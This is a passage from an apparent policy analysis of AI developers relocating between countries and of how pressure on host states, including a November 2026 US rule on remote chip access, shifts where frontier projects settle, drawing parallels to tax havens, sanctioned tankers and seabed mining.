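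There is much less evidence from the United States. Redwood Research may well be right that the US government could stop a frontier developer from leaving, but none has tried. OpenAI and Anthropic may have stayed because they expected the government to block them, or simply because the United States has the most chips, money and AI researchers, and the evidence so far doesn't show which.

These cases became public because they were newsworthy, which probably makes moving look harder than it is. In the second half of 2025, Manus looked like a successful relocation. If it had never attracted a $2 billion acquisition offer, the Chinese government might have left it alone and few people would now discuss it. Mandal cites a Reuters report that Chinese companies' interest in basing themselves in Singapore has accelerated, and some of those companies may have moved without any trouble. Founders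 who set up abroad from the start are even harder to count, because they never relocate a headquarters.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because a company that drops the idea of leaving when its lawyers say the government would stop it does not appear in the news either. Home states could therefore have prevented many more moves than the one sale that China reversed. Neither group is likely to include many frontier developers, though, because a move on that scale would be hard to hide.

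A better record of the less visible moves would combine company registers with job advertisements and data-centre leases. If a developer changed its registered office but still advertised jobs and leased data centres in the same places, it probably moved only on paper. If new research jobs and training capacity appeared mostly abroad for several years, the company might be leaving gradually without announcing it.

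The verdict would be most likely to change if an American frontier developer moved its parent company, leading researchers and next big training run to another country against the US government's wishes, and could still get enough chips for the model after that. A smaller surprise would be a Chinese developer selling itself to a foreign company with Beijing's consent. By contrast, Redwood's argument would be much stronger if an American company signed a lease abroad, applied to export its chips and weights, and was refused in a decision that held up in court.

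## How pressure on host states changes where projects settle

If other states threaten a country for hosting an AI developer, it may turn the developer away, but the developer can then look for another host. Whether pressure ends the project depends on who else would host it and how much moving would cost. No government has yet penalised a state for sheltering a frontier developer, so most of the evidence comes from cases involving bank accounts, oil tankers and seabed mining. An American rule of November 2026 is the first large test involving AI chips.

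### A model with three hosts

Let *G* be what a state gains each year from hosting, after subtracting any harm it suffers itself. Let *p* be the probability that other states penalise it and *C* the yearly cost of the penalty. The state hosts if

*G* > *pC*.

The developer then picks whichever willing host is worth most to it. In the invented example below, the small state imposes no oversight, the middling state inspects occasionally, and the great power wants a say in how the developer uses its models, so the developer prefers the small state. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

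| Host | Gain from hosting | Cost of the penalty | Withdraws when *p* exceeds | Worth to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state | 0.2 | 2 | 10% | 3 |
| Middling state | 1 | 4 | 25% | 2 |
| Great power | 10 | 20 | 50% | 1 |

Without any threat, the developer settles in the small state. Once the probability of a penalty passes 10 per cent, the small state withdraws and the developer goes to the middling one. Above 25 per cent it goes to the great power, and above 50 per cent it has no host left. As the threat grows, the weakest hosts withdraw first, which leaves the project with the state that is hardest to deter.

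The example probably overstates the effect of pressure, because it assumes that states would penalise a great power as readily as a small state, even though a great power can retaliate. If the risk of retaliation keeps *p* at 10 per cent for the great power, it expects to lose $2 billion against a gain of $10 billion, and it will keep hosting however harshly other states treat small hosts. The sabotage threats and the draft treaty discussed earlier would raise *C* for every host, but the risk of retaliation would also make them harder to apply to a great power.

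Pressure can end a project even if it doesn't deter the great power. Suppose the developer could earn $1.5 billion a year by staying at home and obeying the rule it dislikes. When the middling state withdraws, the great power's offer is worth only $1 billion, so the developer stays at home.

Moving costs also affect whether pressure displaces a project. A threat made before construction mostly changes where the developer builds. A threat made afterwards can leave the developer with assets it cannot move, because land, buildings and utilities make up nearly a third of the cost of a large data centre, by Epoch AI's estimate. Bank deposits and ship registrations cost almost nothing to move, so pressure should displace them much more often than AI projects.

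### Why the last haven is the hardest to close

The model keeps each host's gain fixed, but closing one haven can make the others more profitable. *Fighting multiple tax havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2012) shows this in a theoretical study of the OECD's campaign against tax havens. Havens compete for the same customers, which limits what each can charge. When some close, the rest face less competition and earn more, so they are more reluctant to quit. Closing havens one after another therefore costs more than closing them all at once in a "big bang" agreement, and the campaign may stall before every haven has closed.

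Suppose three havens each earn $100 million a year. If one closed, the other two would each earn $250 million, and if a second closed, the last would earn $800 million. To close them one at a time, a coalition would need compensation or threatened losses of at least $100 million a year for the first, $250 million for the second and $800 million for the third, a total of $1.15 billion. If it instead offered an agreement that took effect only when all three signed, each haven would compare the offer with the $100 million it earns now, so the total would be $300 million.

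The saving depends on that all-or-nothing condition. A haven that could refuse while the other two closed would hold out for $800 million. A haven that expected the coalition to approach the havens one at a time would also have a reason to close last, so even the first closure might cost more than $100 million.

Other models of tax competition mostly agree. Pieretti, Pulina and Zanaj find that high-tax countries lose least when all havens comply together and as early as possible, although even identical havens may choose to comply at different times. A later paper co-written by Konrad concludes that, under plausible conditions, worldwide tax coordination is least likely when countries negotiate one after another, with the most unpredictable country last. Campaigners who start with small AI hosts and leave the United States and China for later would roughly follow that order.

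AI havens differ from tax havens in two ways. A tax haven can accept almost unlimited paper profits, but the last AI haven could run out of electricity, leaving some developers with nowhere to go. Chip suppliers' governments can also deny chips to every haven at once, which is close to a big bang and doesn't need the havens' agreement.

Whether a host withstands pressure may also depend on how many developers it expects to attract. Konrad and Stolper's *Coordination and the Fight Against Tax Havens* describes a coordination game in which investors choose a haven partly by guessing whether it will withstand pressure, and the haven withstands pressure only if enough investors come. Suppose a penalty costs a host $300 million a year and each developer brings in $200 million. The host gives in if it has one developer and holds out if it has two. A threat made before any developer arrives could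 therefore prevent a haven from forming, while the same threat might fail a few years later, once two have settled there. If a single frontier developer paid $400 million, the host could hold out with that developer alone, and no coordination would be needed.

### Bank deposits after the 2009 crackdown

In April 2009 the G20 governments threatened tax havens with sanctions unless they agreed to share bank information. To get off an OECD list, a haven had to sign at least 12 treaties promising to answer other governments' requests about account holders. Havens signed hundreds, some with each other or with places such as Greenland and the Faroe Islands, whose residents had little money to hide.

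Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, tested how the treaties affected deposits. They used quarterly figures from the Bank for International Settlements on the deposits that each country's residents held in each of 13 major havens. They could compare, for example, French deposits in Switzerland before and after a treaty between the two countries with deposits in pairs of countries that had no treaty. A treaty reduced the partner country's deposits in the haven by about 11 per cent. The money moved to havens that had no treaty with the depositors' own country, and the least cooperative havens gained most. No significant amount returned home.

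Johannesen and Zucman concluded in *The End Of Banking Secrecy?* (2012) that most evaders did nothing. Those who reacted behaved much like a wealth manager the paper describes. After France and Switzerland amended their treaty in August 2009, secret recordings caught him discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million, with one of France's richest people. He thought it too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or take it back to France, and suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay.

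The deposit figures probably miss some concealment. If a French tax evader puts an account in the name of a Panamanian company, the bank reports a Panamanian depositor, so a treaty can appear to reduce French deposits when only the name on the account has changed.

The next campaign was broader and stronger. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted, banks report foreigners' accounts automatically every year. The first countries began in 2017. Casi, Spengel and Stage estimated in *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (2020) that the standard reduced cross-border deposits in offshore centres by 11.5 per cent. They also found signs that some of the money had moved to the United States, which has not joined.

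That percentage is close to the one for the 2009 treaties, but a deposit that stays in place is no longer necessarily hidden. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimated that households still held offshore wealth equal to about a tenth of world output, as they had a decade earlier, but that only about a quarter of it now escaped tax, whereas most of it had before.

This is good evidence that pressure on many hosts at once can change behaviour, as Elsayyad and Konrad would expect. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from acting on all the havens together, because automatic reports also work much better than answers on request. The largest gap in the system is a great power that no coalition has seriously tried to penalise.

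### Tankers looking for a flag

Moving a tanker to a new flag takes little more than paperwork, and sanctions on ships that carry Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil have caused many such moves. In January 2025 the United States sanctioned more than 180 vessels, most of them tankers in Russia's oil trade. Panama and Barbados began removing sanctioned ships from their registers, and many owners turned to registers with less to lose, such as those of Gambia, Sierra Leone and the Comoros.

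Panama gave in to pressure before Gambia did, although it is a much more important shipping state. In the model's terms, Panama had a high *C*, because it could have lost thousands of ordinary ships over a few dozen suspect tankers. Having a lot of legitimate business can make a state easy to deter, and this may also be true of an AI host with many other customers for its data centres.

Gambia came under pressure in turn, and in November 2025 it removed 72 tankers from its register, saying that their certificates were fraudulent. Other ships had stopped using real registers. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, which tracks Russian energy exports, counted 113 vessels that had sailed under a false flag at some point in the first nine months of 2025. Their operators claimed registration with a state that had never registered them, or with a registry that did not exist.

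A false flag gives a ship little protection because it leaves the ship open to boarding. Dozens of tankers joined Russia's own register in the second half of 2025. Russia had already shown in May that it might defend ships carrying its oil. When Estonia's navy tried to inspect the *Jaguar*, a sanctioned tanker with no valid flag, a Russian fighter jet entered Estonian airspace and the tanker sailed on to a Russian port.

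Russian protection did not work against everyone. In December 2025 the US Coast Guard pursued the *Bella 1*, a tanker under American sanctions, away from the Caribbean. Its crew painted a Russian flag on the hull, and Russia registered it under a new name, *Marinera*. American forces seized it in the North Atlantic on 7 January 2026. A powerful protector deters weaker states from imposing penalties much more than it deters stronger ones.

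The tankers moved to other flags, then turned to concealment, then gathered under a protector, and the oil mostly kept flowing. They are a weaker guide to data centres, because a developer cannot reflag a data centre in Malaysia as Russian. They may be a better guide to what would happen to a developer's company registration or to a small group renting chips through intermediaries.

### Seabed mining and sponsors "of convenience"

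Seabed mining is a closer parallel to AI because it needs expensive equipment and states expected the haven problem before any commercial mining began. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, seabed minerals beyond national waters belong to humanity as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority awards contracts to explore for them. A private company can apply only if a member state sponsors it, and the sponsoring state takes on a duty to supervise the company.

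In 2008 Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, sponsored Nauru Ocean Resources, then a subsidiary of the Canadian company Nautilus Minerals. Tonga sponsored another Nautilus subsidiary. Nauru worried that damage from seabed mining could cost more than the country could ever pay, and in 2010 its questions led the International Seabed Authority to ask an international court what a sponsoring state was liable for.

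The court, the Seabed Disputes Chamber, answered in February 2011. It set out the duties as follows:

- A sponsor must do its best to make the company comply, which includes passing laws and enforcing them.
- Some duties fall on the sponsor directly, such as taking precautions when the science is uncertain and requiring environmental assessments.
- If a company causes damage, the sponsor is liable only if it failed in its own duties and that failure led to the damage.

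Developing states had hoped for lighter duties, but the Chamber held that the same general rules apply to rich and poor sponsoring states. One reason it gave was that companies from rich countries might otherwise set up subsidiaries in poor ones to get weaker supervision. The spread of sponsoring states "of convenience", it reasoned, would undermine high environmental standards everywhere.

Small states continued to sponsor companies after the opinion, which set out how they could limit their liability. Tonga passed a seabed mining law in 2014, and Nauru passed one in 2015. Companies were attracted by access to the seabed as well as by weak rules. The Authority reserves some of the explored seabed for developing countries, so a Canadian company needed a sponsor like Nauru to reach those areas.

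The two subsidiaries later became part of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that wants to collect metal-rich nodules from the Pacific seabed between Hawaii and Mexico. In 2021 Nauru used a clause in the rules to give the Authority two years to finish its mining regulations. The Authority missed the July 2023 deadline, and a growing number of governments called for a moratorium or pause on mining.

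In March 2025 The Metals Company said it would seek permission from the United States instead. The United States never joined the convention, and a 1980 law lets its government license American companies to mine the international seabed. President Trump signed an order in April to speed up these licences, and five days later the company's American subsidiary applied for a mining permit covering about 25,000 square kilometres. In January 2026 the US ocean agency let companies apply for exploration and mining together, and The Metals Company filed a new application for about 65,000 square kilometres.

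The Authority objected that nobody may mine the area without its consent, and in July 2025 it began investigating whether its contractors were breaking their obligations. It can threaten a company's existing contracts but has almost no leverage over the United States.

The company kept its ship, its technology and the seabed it wanted to mine, and changed only the state whose permission it sought. This is one of the clearest cases of an activity moving from a small host inside an international system to a great power outside it. The company left because the international body would not approve mining, not because of pressure on Nauru, which was still a willing sponsor. A treaty on AI could have the same problem if its council delayed licences while a great power stayed outside the treaty.

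Other countries still have some leverage. The company depends on foreign partners, including the offshore contractor Allseas, which is based in Switzerland, a party to the convention. Buyers and insurers might also hesitate over metal with a disputed legal title. A frontier developer sheltering in a great power would probably depend similarly on foreign chip suppliers and customers.

### The American rule of November 2026

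*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the American exemption for rented computing power to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that selling capacity over a network was not subject to its rules. The government has since closed gaps one at a time. It restricted advanced chips going to China in 2022 and extended the restriction to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries in November 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that extension in guidance in May 2026. The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, also covers computing power rented from other companies.

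The rule has two main parts, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

| Part | What needs a licence | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Advanced chips for a data centre anywhere abroad that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo | Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media |
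| Five countries | Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, if the supplier reports the sales |

A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That is about 1/2,000 of Colossus 2, and less than a third of the 2,400 chips that the four Chinese engineers with suitcases probably used in Kuala Lumpur.

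According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network when applying its limit, so a company cannot easily train one model at ten sites with 700 chips each. The rule also covers an operator that buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company. Existing data centres over the limit have 90 days to get a licence, and the bureau will decide applications case by case.

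Host states as well as companies can be penalised under the rule. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may restrict imports from them, require licences for more chips or lower their standing in the export-control system. It can also blacklist people and firms that take part in the evasion. The threat of these penalties is the model's *pC*, except that a country risks them for failing to police its data centres rather than simply for having them.

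It is hard to judge how likely those penalties are. The rule came out as President Trump left for a trip to Asia on which he expected to meet Xi Jinping. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump suggested that, to protect relations with Beijing, his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's own press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Because the government is so divided, its position on enforcement could change.

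The exemption for American companies may matter more to frontier developers than the restrictions do. An American developer can put chips in Malaysia without the licence a Malaysian competitor would need. If the developer moved its parent company to Singapore, it would lose that advantage, so the exemption gives it a reason to stay American even if it builds abroad.

The rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, including its requirement that some American companies keep half their computing power in the United States and its export classification for the most advanced model weights. A later government could have revived either one to limit a gradual move abroad. But the day after the new rule took effect, President Trump threatened to tax companies that build data centres abroad, which would discourage such a move.

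### Where the demand may go

Companies at first restricted supply more than the rule required. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Nvidia stopped deliveries to the four countries while it worked out how to comply. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) describes the suspension as temporary. Nvidia had limited operators to renting half their capacity to Chinese firms, but some chip sellers refused to supply operators that rented them any, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*.

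Companies that fear a penalty often avoid even legal business that comes close to breaking the rule, which makes a modest threat more effective. The effect in the first weeks may therefore be larger than the lasting one, since sellers could become less cautious once they understand the rule.

A large but uncertain amount of business is at stake. Garcia Herrero (2026) estimates in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that 32 per cent of working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China through owners or tenants. The share would rise to 63 per cent if every unknown tenant were Chinese. Garcia Herrero also cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented capacity abroad makes up 23 per cent of China's computing power in 2026.

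American customers are the most obvious replacement for Malaysia's Chinese tenants. Stan reports that Asian data centre operators are trying to attract them, that thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips have gone on sale, and that the price of renting one has fallen by about 7 per cent in a month. If Americans take the space, Malaysia will lose its Chinese tenants but keep its data centres.

Chinese developers may train at home and run their models abroad, according to a forecast that AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) attributes to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The rule's limit covers both training and running models, so running them abroad at scale would still require licences, chips from outside the American system or many small separate sites. Training at home would be slower, since two leading Chinese chips perform 55 to 75 per cent below the H100, according to Garcia Herrero.

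The incentive to move from one host country to another is much weaker than it was for bank deposits in 2009. Shortly before the rule came out, 황 (2026) reported in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다* that the planned list had seven countries, including Norway and South Africa. Neither is on the final list, so a data centre in Norway can buy advanced chips more easily than one in Thailand. But it still needs a licence to supply many of them to a Chinese company, because that part of the rule applies everywhere. Garcia Herrero notes that ByteDance's data centres in Finland may be covered too.

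Projects could move to the United States itself. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), SemiAnalysis's study of the rule and of chip smuggling, points out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in America and use them from abroad. The US government could cut off a site there more easily than one in Johor, so a cautious Chinese developer would probably not use it to train its best model.

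The remaining option for a project is to hide. Nanos and colleagues estimate that Nvidia chips drawing a total of more than 1.5 gigawatts, which is more than Colossus 2 can draw, have reached China despite the restrictions. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much from Taiwan in servers, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures.

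Such a gap does not prove smuggling, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The prices are stronger evidence, since servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, and few ordinary servers cost that much. Closing the legal rental market could make smuggling more profitable, just as closing one haven makes the others richer.

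China has threatened countermeasures, and it dominates the supply of rare earths that American industry needs. Garcia Herrero expects much to depend on talks before the US-China trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. Washington might then grant licences to Chinese tenants in exchange for minerals, which would ease the pressure on host states for reasons unrelated to them.

### Telling deterrence from displacement

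To judge whether the rule had worked, researchers would need to track where tenants went, because a data centre in Malaysia could be busy or empty either way. Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese developers rented the equivalent of 400,000 H100s in Southeast Asia before the rule, and that a year later they rent 60,000 there under licence. Of the 340,000 they no longer rent there, researchers trace 90,000 to new contracts in other foreign countries and 70,000 to extra capacity in China that the developers would not otherwise have built.

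The 90,000 would count as displacement to other hosts, and the 70,000 as concentration, because that work would have moved to the territory of the great power that protects these developers. The work behind the other 180,000 might have ended or gone into hiding. Using October 2026 as the baseline would overstate the fall, since Chinese companies were rushing to secure capacity abroad just before the rule. An average for the first half of that year would be fairer.

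Rental prices could help show whether demand moved to other countries. If it did, prices would fall in Malaysia and rise in the countries that received it. A fall in Malaysia with no rise elsewhere would suggest that the demand had disappeared or continued in secret.

If developers had hidden their projects instead of ending them, chip makers would have sold more chips than anyone could find in known data centres, and the gap in the trade figures would widen. Chinese developers might also release better models than their known computing power could explain, although better training methods would look much the same. If the projects had ended, Chinese models would fall further behind the best American models, and the trade gap would stay flat or shrink.

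The concentration of frontier projects in the United States and China is probably the easiest outcome to measure and the hardest to reverse. Deloitte expects companies from outside these two countries to manage a growing share of AI compute. If that share stopped growing while governments pressured smaller host states, and power and chips were otherwise available, the pressure would have moved frontier projects towards the two countries, which no other state can easily threaten.
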